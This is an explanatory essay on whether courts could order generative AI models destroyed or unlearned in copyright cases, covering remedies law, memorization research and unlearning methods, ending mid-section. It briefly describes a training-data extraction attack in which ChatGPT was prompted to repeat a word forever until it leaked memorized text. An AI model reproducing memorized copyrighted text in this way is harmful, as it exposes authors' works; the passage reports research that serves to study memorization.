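# Machine unlearning as a remedy in generative AI copyright cases

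## What do copyright plaintiffs want destroyed, and what can a court order?

On 27 December 2023 The New York Times sued OpenAI and its investor and partner Microsoft for copyright infringement in a federal court in New York. The newspaper alleged that the companies had copied millions of its articles to build their AI models, and that answers from OpenAI's chatbot, ChatGPT, contained language taken directly from those articles. It asked the court for money, an order to stop the infringement, and the destruction of "all GPT or other LLM models and training sets that incorporate ..." (quoted in Samuelson, 2024, *How to Think About Remedies in the Generative AI Copyright Cases*). GPT is OpenAI's family of large language models (LLMs), the kind of system on which ChatGPT runs, so taken literally, the request covers the company's main product.

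A developer trains a language model by having it predict each next word, or fragment of a word, in a very large body of text. After each round of predictions, software slightly changes the numbers inside the model, called weights or parameters, to make the right word more probable. These numbers make up the model and determine what it writes. The text files are separate, so the developer can delete them and keep running the model. Machine unlearning means changing a trained model so that it behaves as if chosen material had not been in its training data, ideally without the cost of training a new one. If it works, a court would have an option between awarding money and ordering the whole model destroyed.

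OpenAI and Microsoft argue that they did not need permission. United States law allows some unlicensed copying as fair use. To judge this defense, courts weigh four factors: the purpose of the copying, including whether it transforms the original into something new; the nature of the copied work; how much the defendant copied; and the effect on the market for the original. Fair use is lawful, so a court can issue the final orders discussed below only if the defense fails.

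### The powers in the Copyright Act

Section 502(a) of the Copyright Act lets a court grant an injunction, an order to do or stop doing something, "on such terms as it may deem reasonable to prevent or restrain infringement" (reprinted in Open Casebook's *Module 12*). The injunction applies throughout the United States, and a defendant who disobeys it can face contempt proceedings.

The current text of section 503, in the U.S. Code's *Remedies for infringement* (2024), allows a court to impound allegedly infringing copies while a case is pending, along with the "plates, molds, matrices, masters, tapes, film negatives" and other articles that could be used to reproduce them. If the court finds infringement, section 503(b) allows its final judgment to order the "destruction or other reasonable disposition" of the same kinds of objects.

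In 1976, Congress listed what a court can order destroyed in a copyright case, and a neural network would have to fit that list. In *Could a court really order the destruction of ChatGPT*, published in The Conversation, the law professor João Marinotti explained the two ways it could fit by comparing it to vinyl records. A court can order the destruction of a counterfeiter's pirated records and of the master disk used to press them. The New York Times offered arguments for treating ChatGPT as either. Wilf-Townsend (2025), in *The Deletion Remedy*, finds it plausible to treat a model as a master disk if it can generate verbatim or near-verbatim copies of its training data. To treat a model as a pirated record, a court would have to hold that the weights are themselves a copy, which depends on how much of a work they contain.

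The words "other reasonable disposition" leave room for a lesser order. The previous statute provided only for infringing articles to be delivered up for destruction. According to the House of Representatives report on the 1976 Act, the new wording was meant to be more flexible. A judge could have the articles sold, give them to the plaintiff, or choose some other course that would "avoid needless waste and best serve the ends of justice". Destroying a model that was very expensive to train, and that learned mostly from text the plaintiff doesn't own, seems like the kind of waste the new wording was meant to avoid. On that reasoning, a court could accept a model altered so that it no longer reproduces the plaintiff's text.

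But both of the report's examples take the object away from the infringer, while unlearning would let the infringer keep it and use it daily. Handing GPT over to the Times would fit the report's wording better. A judge troubled by this could reach much the same result under section 502 by forbidding the defendant to run the model until the unlearning is done. Neither route has a precedent, since according to Wilf-Townsend no court had addressed model deletion as of 2025.

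### The four-factor test

None of these orders follows automatically from a finding of infringement. The leading authority is *eBay v. MercExchange*, a patent case that the Supreme Court decided in 2006. A jury had found that eBay infringed a patent on an electronic marketplace. The trial court refused an injunction, partly because MercExchange was willing to license its patents. The appeals court reversed, applying a general rule that injunctions follow infringement except in unusual cases. The Supreme Court rejected both approaches. Its opinion, available in full from WIPO, the United Nations agency for intellectual property, requires a plaintiff seeking a permanent injunction to show four things:

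1. it has suffered an irreparable injury;
2. legal remedies such as money damages cannot adequately compensate for that injury;
3. the balance of hardships between the two sides justifies an order;
4. the order would not harm the public interest.

The Court added that it treats copyright the same way. One of the precedents it cited was *New York Times v. Tasini* (2001), in which the Times was the infringer.

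The first two factors are awkward for publishers because publishers sell licenses. Roberts (2026), in *Disgorgement & Destruction*, thinks that past offers to license may persuade judges that money can repair the harm. In *eBay*, however, the Supreme Court refused to treat willingness to license as decisive by itself. The damages available also count against destruction. Copyright owners who registered their works in time can claim statutory damages, which Samuelson puts at $750 to $30,000 per work and up to $150,000 for willful infringement. The publishers in the Times litigation assert 10.8 million works, according to Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times*. If each work qualified separately, the minimum statutory damages would be $8.1 billion.

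Compensation for past copying cannot stop a model from reproducing an article in the future. Wilf-Townsend similarly argues that a company that profits from a model will keep using it if doing so brings no further penalty. This is the best argument for an order aimed at the model, but it supports any order that would end the reproduction, of which destruction is the most severe.

On hardship and the public interest, defendants are likely to rely on Justice Anthony Kennedy's concurrence in *eBay*, which three other justices joined. Kennedy thought damages might well be enough when a patented invention is "but a small component" of a product and the patent owner uses the threat of an injunction for leverage in negotiations. One newspaper's archive is similarly a small part of GPT-4's training data. OpenAI reportedly trained the model on 13 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), a figure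 that Wilf-Townsend cites. But Kennedy was writing about firms that use patents mainly to collect fees. The Times publishes what it owns and says that ChatGPT competes with it, so the argument applies only in part.

### Must destruction be "the only remedy"?

Under the stricter rule in Marinotti's article, courts can order destruction only if it would not prevent lawful activities and is "the only remedy" that could prevent infringement. OpenAI could then avoid having to destroy ChatGPT by showing that it has legitimate uses, or that a milder remedy would suffice, such as retraining without the Times's articles or adding software guardrails.

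The statute contains neither condition. Section 503(b) says that a court "may" order destruction or another reasonable disposition, and Congress widened that discretion in 1976, according to the House report. The Conversation's article cites no authority for the rule, and the case law that Wilf-Townsend cites supports a different test. In *Softketeers v. Regal West* (2023), a federal trial court in California applied the four-factor test to destruction, citing *Adobe v. Feather*, a 2012 decision from Connecticut. Trial-court rulings do not bind other judges, but these fit the statute's text and the reasoning of *eBay*.

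Under Marinotti's rule, a defendant who proved that unlearning prevents further infringement would be entitled to keep the model. Under the four-factor test, that proof is one consideration among several, and a judge could still order destruction, for instance because the infringement was deliberate. The second factor compares an injunction with money damages, so it doesn't directly address unlearning. A defendant would argue for a milder order mainly under the balance of hardships, by claiming that it would give the plaintiff nearly everything destruction would, with far less hardship to the defendant. Wilf-Townsend lists both the availability of more tailored alternatives and the defendant's culpability among the traditional considerations of equity.

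### Obstacles to destroying a model

In February 2024 Samuelson, a copyright scholar at the University of California, Berkeley, reviewed the remedies sought in the 16 generative AI complaints then on file. Four explicitly asked for models to be destroyed, and the Times's request went furthest. Samuelson thought other plaintiffs might add the request later or include it in a demand for an injunction, but saw three problems with it.

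Training sets and models are separate, and different organizations may make them. Stability AI trained its image generator, Stable Diffusion, on a set of links to online images prepared by LAION, a German nonprofit. A court could therefore find that someone copied works unlawfully to train a model and still find the model itself lawful. A plaintiff might argue that the unlawful copying makes the model unlawful too, borrowing the "fruit of the poisonous tree" doctrine, under which criminal courts exclude evidence derived from an illegal search. Samuelson reports that courts have so far been unwilling to apply such a theory in copyright cases.

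Stability AI says it has released Stable Diffusion as open-source software, and copies have spread widely. A court could order the company to destroy its own copies and stop using the model, but it could not recall the copies held by others. Unlearning an open model has the same limit, because a corrected version does not change copies people have already downloaded.

Destruction is also discretionary. Samuelson expects judges to consider the non-infringing material in a training set, the money invested in the model and the effect on the public. Later writers have built on this to argue about proportionality. The Times's request would require the destruction of any model that "incorporates" a Times work, however little that work contributed to it. Wilf-Townsend calls this kind of demand a "no bad bytes" rule and warns that it can be grossly disproportionate. Roberts is more sympathetic to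 the newspaper, but accepts that complete destruction would in most cases go further than the wrong justifies. She instead proposes erasure causally linked to the infringed material, or "partial destruction to the extent feasible". Whether anyone can partially destroy a model in this sense is a technical question, and Roberts notes that proper and improper learning are probably intermingled in the model.

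### What has happened since 2024

The settlement of *Bartz v. Anthropic*, a large copyright case, required the company to delete pirated books but not its trained models. Three authors sued Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, in August 2024, alleging that it had downloaded more than seven million pirated books from online "shadow libraries". According to Kawrani and Joshi, two law students writing for the Tech Law Forum at NALSAR, an Indian law university, Judge William Alsup held in June 2025 that training on lawfully acquired books could be fair use, but that acquiring and keeping pirated copies was infringement. They report that the parties settled that August for at least $1.5 billion, and that Anthropic promised to delete the pirated data sets within thirty days of a final ruling.

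Kawrani and Joshi regard this as an incomplete remedy because the models retain whatever they learned from the books. But Alsup had found infringement in the pirated library, not in training as such, so the plaintiffs had little ground for a claim on the models. A settlement also sets no precedent on section 503(b).

In *Thomson Reuters v. Ross*, Thomson Reuters, which owns the legal database Westlaw, accused the start-up ROSS Intelligence of copying Westlaw's headnotes to train a legal search tool. Headnotes are short editorial summaries of the points of law in a judgment. Thomson Reuters also asked the court to order the model destroyed. Samuelson expected a trial in August 2024 and thought the case might show within a year how receptive courts would be to such requests. Instead, Judge Stephanos Bibas granted Thomson Reuters partial summary judgment, a ruling without trial on part of the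 case, in February 2025, and ROSS appealed.

On 29 September 2026, the Court of Appeals for the Third Circuit affirmed in *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. ROSS Intelligence Inc*, holding that the headnotes were original enough for copyright and that ROSS's use of them was not fair (Montgomery-Reeves, 2026). Law360's *3rd Circ. Affirms Thomson Reuters' Westlaw AI Copyright Win* describes the decision as the first US appellate ruling on whether AI training can be fair use. Neither holding concerns remedies. The appeal was also interlocutory, meaning it came before the end of the case, and section 503(b) allows destruction only as part of a final judgment.

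Even an eventual order against ROSS would be a weak guide to the Times case. Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight* notes that the panel specified it was not deciding a generative AI case, although Samuelson had counted the ROSS case as one in 2024. ROSS is also defunct, so losing its model would cause little hardship.

The Times case has now reached the fair use question as well. The Justice Department has sided with the defendants, telling the judge that training on copyrighted texts should not expose developers to broad liability, according to Law360's *DOJ Backs OpenAI, Microsoft Fair Use Defense In NYT IP Case*. The news organizations have asked the judge not to rule that training is fair use. The motions for summary judgment were still undecided when Rijo reported on the case on 2 November 2026.

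It is less clear whether the Times still wants the destruction it asked for in 2023. Roberts lists destruction among the remedies sought but cites the original complaint, and Rijo's short summary of the news plaintiffs' demands mentions only damages per article.

The court may also split the question, as Alsup did. The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, has asked to file a brief arguing that training ChatGPT's models was probably fair use, but that the chatbot's practice of fetching web pages and reproducing them in its answers probably is not. Destroying a model or using unlearning would be a poor remedy for the second practice, because the fetched text comes from the web and not from the weights. If the court held that the training was lawful but that news stories reproduced from the weights were infringing, the Times could still argue that the model is an article for making infringing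 copies. That argument would depend on how much of the Times's journalism the weights hold.

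## Does a trained model contain the works it learned from?

In its complaint, the Times set passages written by GPT-4 beside the articles it said the model had copied. One was the newspaper's investigation of taxi medallions, the permits that New York City sells to cab owners. Given the start of a passage, GPT-4 continued it almost word for word for several paragraphs. It wrote "yellow cabs" where the article had "signature yellow cabs", and left out a paragraph about the more than $855 million the city had made from medallions. OpenAI answered that the Times had "intentionally manipulated prompts" and that such copying was "a rare bug".

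In *The Files Are in the Computer* (2025), the computer scientist Cooper and the law professor Grimmelmann treat the passage as evidence about the model itself, regardless of how the Times obtained it. Their essay, first written in 2024, is a leading statement of the view that a model can be a copy of a work in the legal sense.

### Memorization, extraction and regurgitation

On their definition, a model has memorized a piece of training data when:

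1. someone could reconstruct from the model, by any means,
2. an exact or near-exact copy
3. of a substantial portion
4. of that specific piece of training data.

Most of what a model learns is not memorized. An image generator can combine what it learned from many pictures to draw Darth Vader having a bicycle accident in the English town of Telford, a scene that no training image shows. The model has not memorized that drawing, but the drawing might still infringe the copyright in the character.

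Extraction means that a user deliberately gets a model to output a near-exact copy of training material. Regurgitation means that the model outputs such a copy, whatever the user intended. Both happen when someone runs the model, whereas memorization happens during training. A model can therefore contain text that it has never output. Cooper and Grimmelmann compare this, imperfectly, to Google Books, which stores scans of every page, including some it never shows users.

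Their argument that regurgitated text must be in the weights works by elimination. The Times's prompt did not contain the rest of the taxi article. Chance cannot explain the match, because the number of possible continuations is immense. The text must then have come from the model, and a model consists of its weights. (This assumes that the system did not fetch the article from the web, as chatbots now can.)

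The economist Tyler Cowen mocked the Times's claim by saying one could also "find" the article in a toothpick if one measured it the right way and converted the length into text. But the measuring instructions would have to contain the whole article. Similarly, getting ChatGPT to repeat a passage supplied in the prompt doesn't show that the model contains it, since ChatGPT can repeat a newly invented passage equally well. A prompt can extract memorized text without resembling it, however. Researchers led by a team at Google DeepMind told ChatGPT to repeat the word "book" forever, and it eventually produced a near-exact copy of an online biography of the novelist Holly Black. With prompts of this kind, they recovered more than ten thousand training examples for about $200.

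### How much do models memorize?

Studies usually report average memorization across a whole training set, but copyright cases concern particular works. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues therefore measured memorization book by book in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (2025). They tested 14 models whose weights are public on 200 books from Books3, a pirated collection of nearly 200,000. They drew half of the books at random and chose the other half themselves, including works by authors who were suing Meta.

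The method moves through a book ten characters at a time. At each step it takes a passage of 100 tokens, gives the model the first 50 and calculates the probability that the model would continue with exactly the next 50. That probability is the product of the probabilities of the individual tokens:

p = Pr(token 51 | tokens 1–50) × Pr(token 52 | tokens 1–51) × … × Pr(token 100 | tokens 1–99)

A product of 50 such numbers is normally tiny. Even if the model gave every correct token a 90% chance, p would be about 0.5%. The researchers counted a passage as extracted if p was at least 0.1%, or about one success in a thousand attempts. To check that this threshold ruled out lucky guesses, they ran the same test on books published after the models' training ended. Apart from the copyright notice and popular quotations, no passage in one such novel reached a trillionth of the threshold.

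Most models had not memorized most books, but there were extreme exceptions. This table gives the percentage of each of two books that Cooper and colleagues could extract in 50-token pieces at three higher thresholds. Richard Kadrey, who wrote *Sandman Slim*, was the lead plaintiff against Meta.

| Model | Book | p ≥ 1% | p ≥ 10% | p ≥ 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B (Meta) | *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* | 90.89 | 75.44 | 43.26 |
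| Llama 3.1 70B (Meta) | *Sandman Slim* | 0.38 | 0.28 | 0.12 |
| Llama 1 65B (Meta) | *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* | 25.48 | 15.00 | 4.40 |
| Llama 1 65B (Meta) | *Sandman Slim* | 0.27 | 0.13 | 0.10 |
| Pythia 12B | *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.08 |
| Pythia 12B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.34 | 0.32 | 0.26 |

Llama 3.1 70B can reproduce nearly an entire *Harry Potter* book when prompted with only its first few words. Its extraction rate across randomly chosen passages from Books3 is only about 0.6%, so a defendant can truthfully call memorization rare even when its model contains nearly all of a novel.

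The results probably understate memorization, because the researchers set a strict threshold and counted only exact matches. But they cover open models, so they are not direct evidence about GPT-4 or newspaper articles. Models are more likely to memorize text that is repeated in training, and the Times alleges that OpenAI trained more often on sources it considered high quality, including the newspaper's own articles. If that is right, the level of memorization for some of those articles may be closer to that of *Harry Potter* than *Sandman Slim*. A court that wanted proof for each of the 10.8 million works in the litigation would still need each one tested.

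### Is a model that memorized a work a copy of it?

Under section 101 of the Copyright Act, a copy is a physical object that holds a work in stable form, stored by any method "now known or later developed". People must be able to perceive, reproduce or otherwise communicate the work from the object, directly or "with the aid of a machine or device". Cooper and Grimmelmann argue that a stored model is a copy of any work it has memorized, because a computer can reproduce the work from it.

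In their view, a model can contain a work even if its weights look nothing like the work. A digital photograph is also a long list of numbers until software displays it. In 1908 the Supreme Court held that player-piano rolls were not copies of the music, partly because nobody reads them as sheet music, but Congress brought the rolls under copyright the next year. A model can also contain a work that it reproduces only some of the time, as long as the probability is high enough to rule out coincidence. Similarly, a jukebox that plays the chosen record on half of all attempts still contains the record.

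Cooper and Grimmelmann consider a counterargument from section 503(a) of the Copyright Act, which lists infringing "copies" separately from the articles used to make them. If Congress considered these different things, a model might be only an article for making copies. They reply that every article on the list also fits the Act's definition of a copy. They find it hard to imagine a court excusing someone who sold a copyrighted photograph as a negative instead of a print.

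Their reading fits the definition better, although it makes part of the list redundant. The choice affects liability more than a court's power to order destruction, which covers both categories. A developer that makes an infringing copy is directly liable, whatever it knew or intended. If the model is merely equipment, the developer can compare it to a video recorder. In *Sony v. Universal* (1984), the Supreme Court held that selling recorders did not make Sony liable for its customers' infringements, because the machines had substantial lawful uses.

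Cooper and Grimmelmann take no side in the pending lawsuits. A copy doesn't necessarily infringe, since the work may be in the public domain or the developer may have a license. A model that has memorized protected work may also be fair use, and they think arguing this is a better defense than denying that the model is a copy. Courts have often excused copies that a computer system stores but never shows to users. In their view, a company that relies on those cases has to make sure that the copying stays inside its system.

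### Two objections

Oren Bracha, a law professor at the University of Texas, argues that training extracts only "meta-information" about how works are made. Copyright does not protect such information, and he thinks physical copying that only gives access to it falls outside copyright. Cooper and Grimmelmann reply that a model could not reproduce an article's exact wording if it had kept only information about the article.

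They take Bracha's alternative argument, which rests on the merger doctrine, more seriously. Courts do not protect expression that cannot be separated from an idea, so perhaps a developer is allowed to memorize some expression if that is the only way to learn the unprotected patterns. This depends on whether a model must memorize expression to be useful. Research suggests that some memorization may help or even be necessary, but that would hardly show that Llama needed to keep all of *Harry Potter*.

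*We Should Separate Memorization from Copyright* (Haviv, Elkin-Koren and colleagues, 2026), by a group of Israeli computer scientists and legal scholars, accepts that weights carry information about training data but denies that extracting a work proves the model is a copy. Standard software can open a PDF without any information about its contents, whereas extraction is unreliable, and the person doing it often supplies part of the work. The paper also gives the example of an encrypted file whose key nobody has. The file holds all the information in the original, but arguably isn't a copy because nobody can retrieve the work.

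The encryption example is persuasive for works that no one can recover from a model, but much weaker for *Harry Potter*, which can be recovered by prompting a model with the opening words. Haviv and colleagues also rely on cases about who makes a copy. In the *Cablevision* case, the court held that the subscribers who chose which programs to record, not the cable company, had made the recordings. That may help a developer when a user prompts a model for an article, but it does not obviously help with a copy that the developer created by training the model.

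They argue more convincingly that memorization is a poor measure of infringement. A model may memorize phone numbers or stock phrases, which copyright does not protect. It may also draw a recognizable Super Mario without reproducing any training image, and so infringe without memorizing. They therefore want courts and researchers to assess a model's outputs instead of the contents of its weights.

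### The rulings in Munich and London

In November 2025, courts in Germany and England reached opposite results within a week. According to Taylor Wessing's *Regional Court of Munich I* (2025), GEMA, a German collecting society that manages music rights, accused OpenAI of memorizing lyrics by nine well-known German authors, which its chatbot reproduced largely verbatim in response to simple requests. On 11 November the Munich court held that GPT-4 and GPT-4o contained the lyrics and that this was itself a reproduction under copyright law, even though the weights stored the lyrics only as probabilities. PwC's *LG München* reports that the court considered the lyrics too long and complex for the chatbot to have produced them by chance.

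The court ordered OpenAI to stop reproducing the lyrics and storing them on infrastructure in Germany, according to Hogan Lovells' *GEMA v. OpenAI (Regional Court Munich I)*. It also held the company liable for damages, in an amount to be set later. The judges acknowledged that a developer cannot easily remove training data from a model, but still held OpenAI responsible for preventing further infringement. Bird & Bird's *Landmark ruling of the Munich Regional Court (GEMA v OpenAI) on copyright* suggests that compliance may require output filters, licenses or retraining. A filter alone seems insufficient under the court's reasoning, because the lyrics would remain in the weights.

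The ruling was under appeal in April 2026, according to the law professor Förster (2026), who also notes that some German scholars agree with the court. But Wyczik argues in *Lost in (incidental) memorization* that the judges mistook a side effect of training for copying and undermined the European exception for text and data mining.

The same court repeated its view on 31 July 2026, when it found that the music generator Suno had memorized songs from GEMA's repertoire, as Morrison Foerster's *Munich Regional Court Finds Unlicensed AI Music Training Infringing* reports. The order, published by LG München I (2026), forbids Suno from reproducing the works to train a music model without GEMA's consent, even in the United States. Each violation can cost up to €250,000.

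In the English case, the photo agency Getty Images sued Stability AI over Stable Diffusion. It dropped its claim about training because it had no evidence that the training took place in the United Kingdom (Tobitt, 2025). It still claimed secondary infringement, which covers dealing in infringing copies that someone else made. According to Adde (2026) in *Getty Images v Stability AI*, Getty argued that the model's weights were an infringing copy because making them in the United Kingdom would have infringed its rights, and that Stability had brought them into the country.

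On 4 November 2025 the High Court found that Stable Diffusion embodied no infringing copies of Getty's works. It accepted, however, that an "article" under the English statute can be intangible, so a model can be one, as the law firm CMS explains. The judge allowed Getty to appeal on the meaning of "infringing copy", a question on which she said "the minds of reasonable lawyers may differ", according to the official transcript, The National Archives' *Getty Images (US), Inc & Ors v Stability AI Ltd*. The appeal was due before the Court of Appeal in November 2026, according to Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty’s appeal won’t address all UK AI copyright questions*.

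The two rulings, neither of which binds American courts, conflict less than their results suggest. The courts applied different statutes to different models, and the Munich judges had outputs containing the lyrics before them. The London ruling does not establish that image models never memorize. Researchers had earlier extracted a near-exact copy of a training photograph, a portrait of Ann Graham Lotz, from a version of Stable Diffusion. If Getty had proved the same for its own pictures, the London court would have faced a question closer to the one in Munich.

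### What this means for a remedy

If a model is an infringing copy, blocking its outputs leaves that copy in place, so a complete remedy has to apply to the weights. But a work has no known location in the weights, since each weight can contribute to many works and concepts, and training creates no index of where works are stored. Cooper and Grimmelmann note that no available tool is guaranteed to find which weights encode a given passage, and that no known method can guarantee that a model has not memorized something it was trained on. A failed extraction shows only that one technique did not work, and the statute's words "later developed" suggest that a technique discovered in the future could still reveal a copy.

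Leaving a work out of the training data gives much better assurance, though even that can fail if other sources quote the work. Cooper and colleagues tested Phi 4, whose developers did not train it on whole copyrighted books. It could still reproduce a few famous quotations from one of those books, probably because it had learned them from other sources.

If only outputs infringe, the developer may not have to change the weights. In November 2026 an adviser to the European Union's highest court suggested that Google could be liable for infringing answers from its Gemini chatbot, according to Law360's *AI Developers Get Warning Shot With EU Google Opinion*. A reliable output filter could address that kind of liability without removing the work from the model. It would work only where the developer controls the whole system, because anyone who downloads an open model can run it without the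 filter.

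## Can unlearning take a work out of a model?

Researchers use "unlearning" to mean either removal, which takes the information about a work out of a model's weights, or suppression, which keeps the work out of the model's outputs even if the weights still contain it. A copyright owner needs removal if the model itself is an infringing copy, but suppression may be enough if only the outputs infringe.

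Cooper, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think*, draw this distinction and warn against treating either goal as a substitute for the other. The authors, who include Grimmelmann and Samuelson, describe five mismatches between unlearning methods and what people expect of them:

1. Suppressing outputs does not remove the data, so it would not satisfy a law that requires removal.
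2. Removing data does not reliably suppress outputs, because a model generalizes from the data that remain.
3. A model is not the same as its outputs. Researchers usually test a sample of outputs, and a user can put the missing information back through a prompt.
4. Changing a model does not control what people do with its outputs.
5. Removal and suppression can both damage abilities that nobody meant to change.

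Deleting a work's files may not prevent infringement, because courts ask whether an output is substantially similar to the protected expression. CommonCanvas is an image generator trained only on pictures with Creative Commons licenses. Its training set contains no unlicensed copyrighted images of Mickey Mouse, but it includes people's own photographs of the character, for instance from Disney World. Given the prompt "Mickey Mouse", the model draws a figure that a court could find substantially similar to Disney's.

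A broader deletion removes too much. To keep a model from drawing Mickey, a developer might have to delete other cartoon mice too, and the model could then no longer produce lawful parodies. No program can reliably separate infringing outputs from lawful ones, because the legal tests for substantial similarity are subjective.

News articles are an easier case, because copyright does not protect the facts in them. Xu, Ni and colleagues (2025), in *Forgetting-MarI*, imagine a developer that is allowed to train on a Washington Post article but not on a New York Times article about the same event. They argue that unlearning should remove only what the Times article added, such as its phrasing, and leave the facts both articles report.

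### Retraining from scratch

The strongest method is to delete the disputed files and train a new model on the rest, so those files cannot influence the new weights. Researchers call this the "gold standard", but it is often too expensive for the largest models because the developer has to start training over.

Unlearning a work also depends on finding every copy of it. Jha, Allouah and colleagues (2026), in *What to Forget in Unlearning?*, traced how song lyrics spread across the web. Lines from "Never Gonna Give You Up" appear in a Python file, a newspaper report about a flash mob and a restaurant review. In one collection of training text, passages from the song matched at least 147 documents. New works can also contain older text. A song by The Weeknd quotes a poem from 1910, so a model may have learned those lines without being trained on the song.

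### Sharded training

Sharded training reduces the computation needed for retraining. The best-known version is SISA, which Bourtoule and colleagues introduced in 2021. A developer splits the training data into shards, trains a separate model on each, and combines their outputs. To delete an item, the developer retrains only the model whose shard contained it. This gives the same guarantee as retraining everything.

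Suppose a developer uses 1,000 shards of equal size. Deleting one work that appears once means retraining one shard, or about 0.1% of the full job. If the plaintiffs' works are spread at random, the expected number of shards affected by k works is 1,000 × (1 − 0.999^k):

| Works to delete | Shards to retrain |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1 |
| 100 | 95 |
| 1,000 | 632 |
| 10,000 | practically all 1,000 |
| 10.8 million | all 1,000 |

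The news plaintiffs assert 10.8 million works, which would average about 10,800 per shard and eliminate the saving. Less than a thousandth of those works would have the same effect. A single song that appears in 147 documents would affect about 137 shards.

A developer could avoid some retraining by giving each publisher its own shard, although copies of the publisher's works on other websites would still end up in other shards. Cooper, Choquette-Choo and colleagues note that shards can't be added to a model that has already been trained, and that most such methods were designed for systems that sort things into categories, not for generative AI. Each of the 1,000 models would also learn from only a thousandth of the text, so each would probably be a poor language model.

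### Approximate unlearning

Approximate unlearning starts with the existing model and adjusts its weights with a short round of further training. Most methods try to minimize some version of this quantity:

J(θ) = L_forget(θ) + λ × L_retain(θ)

- θ stands for the model's weights.
- L_forget measures how strongly the model still favors the listed passages. In the simplest method, gradient ascent, it is the average logarithm of the probability that the model gives them.
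- L_retain is the model's ordinary prediction error on other text, so it rises if the model gets worse at everything else.
- λ is a number the developer chooses to set how much preserving other abilities counts against forgetting.

The logarithm of a probability has no lower limit, so gradient ascent can keep lowering a passage's probability until the model stops working properly. Negative preference optimization (NPO) slows this collapse, according to *SoK*, an overview of the field (Ren, Xing and colleagues, 2025). Its updates weaken as a passage becomes less likely than it was in the original model.

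A low J means that the listed passages have become improbable and that the model still predicts other text well. The formula does not compare the model with one that was never trained on the work. Ren and colleagues classify gradient ascent and NPO as attempts at removal, but they also report evidence that many such methods work more like suppression.

### Output filters

An output filter is software that checks each of a model's responses and blocks or changes those that contain protected material. It removes nothing from the model and does not require retraining. A developer can update it whenever a new complaint arrives.

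But a filter has to recognize what it blocks. Cooper, Choquette-Choo and colleagues point out that a filter for Spider-Man probably needs training on pictures of him, so the system as a whole still holds information about the character. A filter for Times articles might similarly need the newspaper's archive, or data derived from it. Filters also make mistakes and can block lawful uses such as parody.

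### Early tests on Harry Potter

The best-known early experiment was *Who's Harry Potter?* (2023), in which Eldan and Russinovich tried to make a language model forget J. K. Rowling's novels. Their method trained the model to give replacement answers, so later researchers classified it as editing the model's knowledge instead of removing it. The experiment also targeted knowledge about the books, which is broader than their protected text. *LLM Unlearning Without an Expert Curated Dataset* (2025) reports that, in a later version of the task, artificial textbook chapters about the subject worked better than excerpts from the novels.

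In 2024 Shi and colleagues introduced MUSE, a benchmark that assesses unlearning in six ways. As *Attention Smoothing Is All You Need For Unlearning* (2026) explains, the verbatim test gives a model the beginning of a passage and measures how much its continuation overlaps with the original. The knowledge test checks the model's answers to questions against the correct ones. MUSE also includes a model retrained without the disputed text, for comparison.

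*SAUL* (2026), named after the unlearning method it proposes, gives these results for the Harry Potter books and the model Llama-2-7B. Higher scores mean more overlap with the real text or answers.

| Model | Verbatim text of the books | Knowledge of the books | Knowledge it should keep |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 99.8 | 59.4 | 66.9 |
| Retrained without the books | 14.3 | 28.9 | 74.5 |
| After SAUL | 0.00 | 0.77 | 48.25 |

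SAUL cut the model's verbatim score to zero, which is excellent for a copyright owner worried about copying. A model never trained on the books scores 14.3, because even a continuation written without knowledge of the original shares some words with it. SAUL therefore made the model worse at continuing these passages than one that had never been trained on them. The model also had about a third less of the knowledge it should have kept than the retrained model did.

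### Newer tests on verbatim text

MUSE gives the unlearning method the passages to forget. A court order would more likely name works, leaving the developer to find the relevant text. Jha and colleagues therefore tested the whole process on 4,616 hit songs and 50 books, using six models with 7 billion to 32 billion parameters. For each model, they chose 50 works it could partly reproduce. They used the Books3 study's 0.1% threshold to count extractable passages.

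The researchers searched large text collections for material overlapping with the chosen works, then used SimNPO, a simpler variant of NPO, to unlearn what they found. On average, this reduced the extractable passages from the chosen works by only about 21%. It reduced the extractable passages from other works by 23% to 26%.

They then applied SimNPO to the same passages they would use in the test. This reduced the extractable text of the chosen works by 99.4%, but it also reduced that of other works by 86.3%. To see whether SimNPO itself caused the drop in other works, they tried two other methods, UNDIAL and RMU, on three of the models. UNDIAL trains a model on adjusted versions of its own predictions, while RMU disrupts the model's internal representation of the passages. The last column shows the average change across six tests of abilities such as mathematics and reading.

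| Method | Reduction for chosen works | Reduction for other works | Change in general ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimNPO | 100.0% | 84.9% | −5.1 points |
| UNDIAL | 100.0% | 84.1% | +0.1 points |
| RMU | 67.5% | 66.1% | −5.9 points |

The UNDIAL result is the best evidence here for developers, because the method eliminated the extractable text without reducing average ability. The effect on other works is also less damaging than it looks, since a chatbot rarely needs to recite songs and novels, and a developer facing other lawsuits might prefer that it couldn't. But some of the lost text was in the public domain, and the pattern suggests that these methods weaken verbatim recall in general instead of removing one work.

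Some losses were also much larger than the averages. Under SimNPO, Llama 3.1 8B lost 37.6 percentage points on a reasoning test. All six models are small by current standards, and results from requests to remove 50 works are weak evidence of how unlearning would handle a request to remove millions.

The evidence for music is weaker still. In *No Encore*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2025) tried to make the music generator MusicGen forget roughly 500 licensed tracks, and they describe their results as preliminary. A standard measure of audio error rose from 3.3 to 3.9 on prompts for music the model was supposed to forget. On other prompts, the error rose from 4.9 to between 9.5 and 9.9, so the unlearning damaged the music the model was meant to keep more than the music it was meant to forget.

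### Paraphrase, plot and style

A model can stop reciting a novel and still write something very close to it. In *The Erasure Illusion*, Jia, Li and colleagues (2025) tested this with three language models and three sets of text, one of them a fantasy novel. They derived differently worded passages that a model could have learned from the original text. In 61.1% of their comparisons, the measures of unlearning gave inconsistent results for the original text and the derived passages. Usually the model seemed to have forgotten less of the derived passages.

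This is not always a failure under copyright law, because a model may lawfully retain information about a novel's plot. It becomes a problem if the model's output closely imitates the plot and characters. Scharrenberg and Sun (2026), in *Probing Stylistic Appropriation using Large Language Models*, measured this kind of similarity directly. They trained a small Llama model on translated passages from Dutch literature published before 1900, then used NPO to unlearn some of the authors and books.

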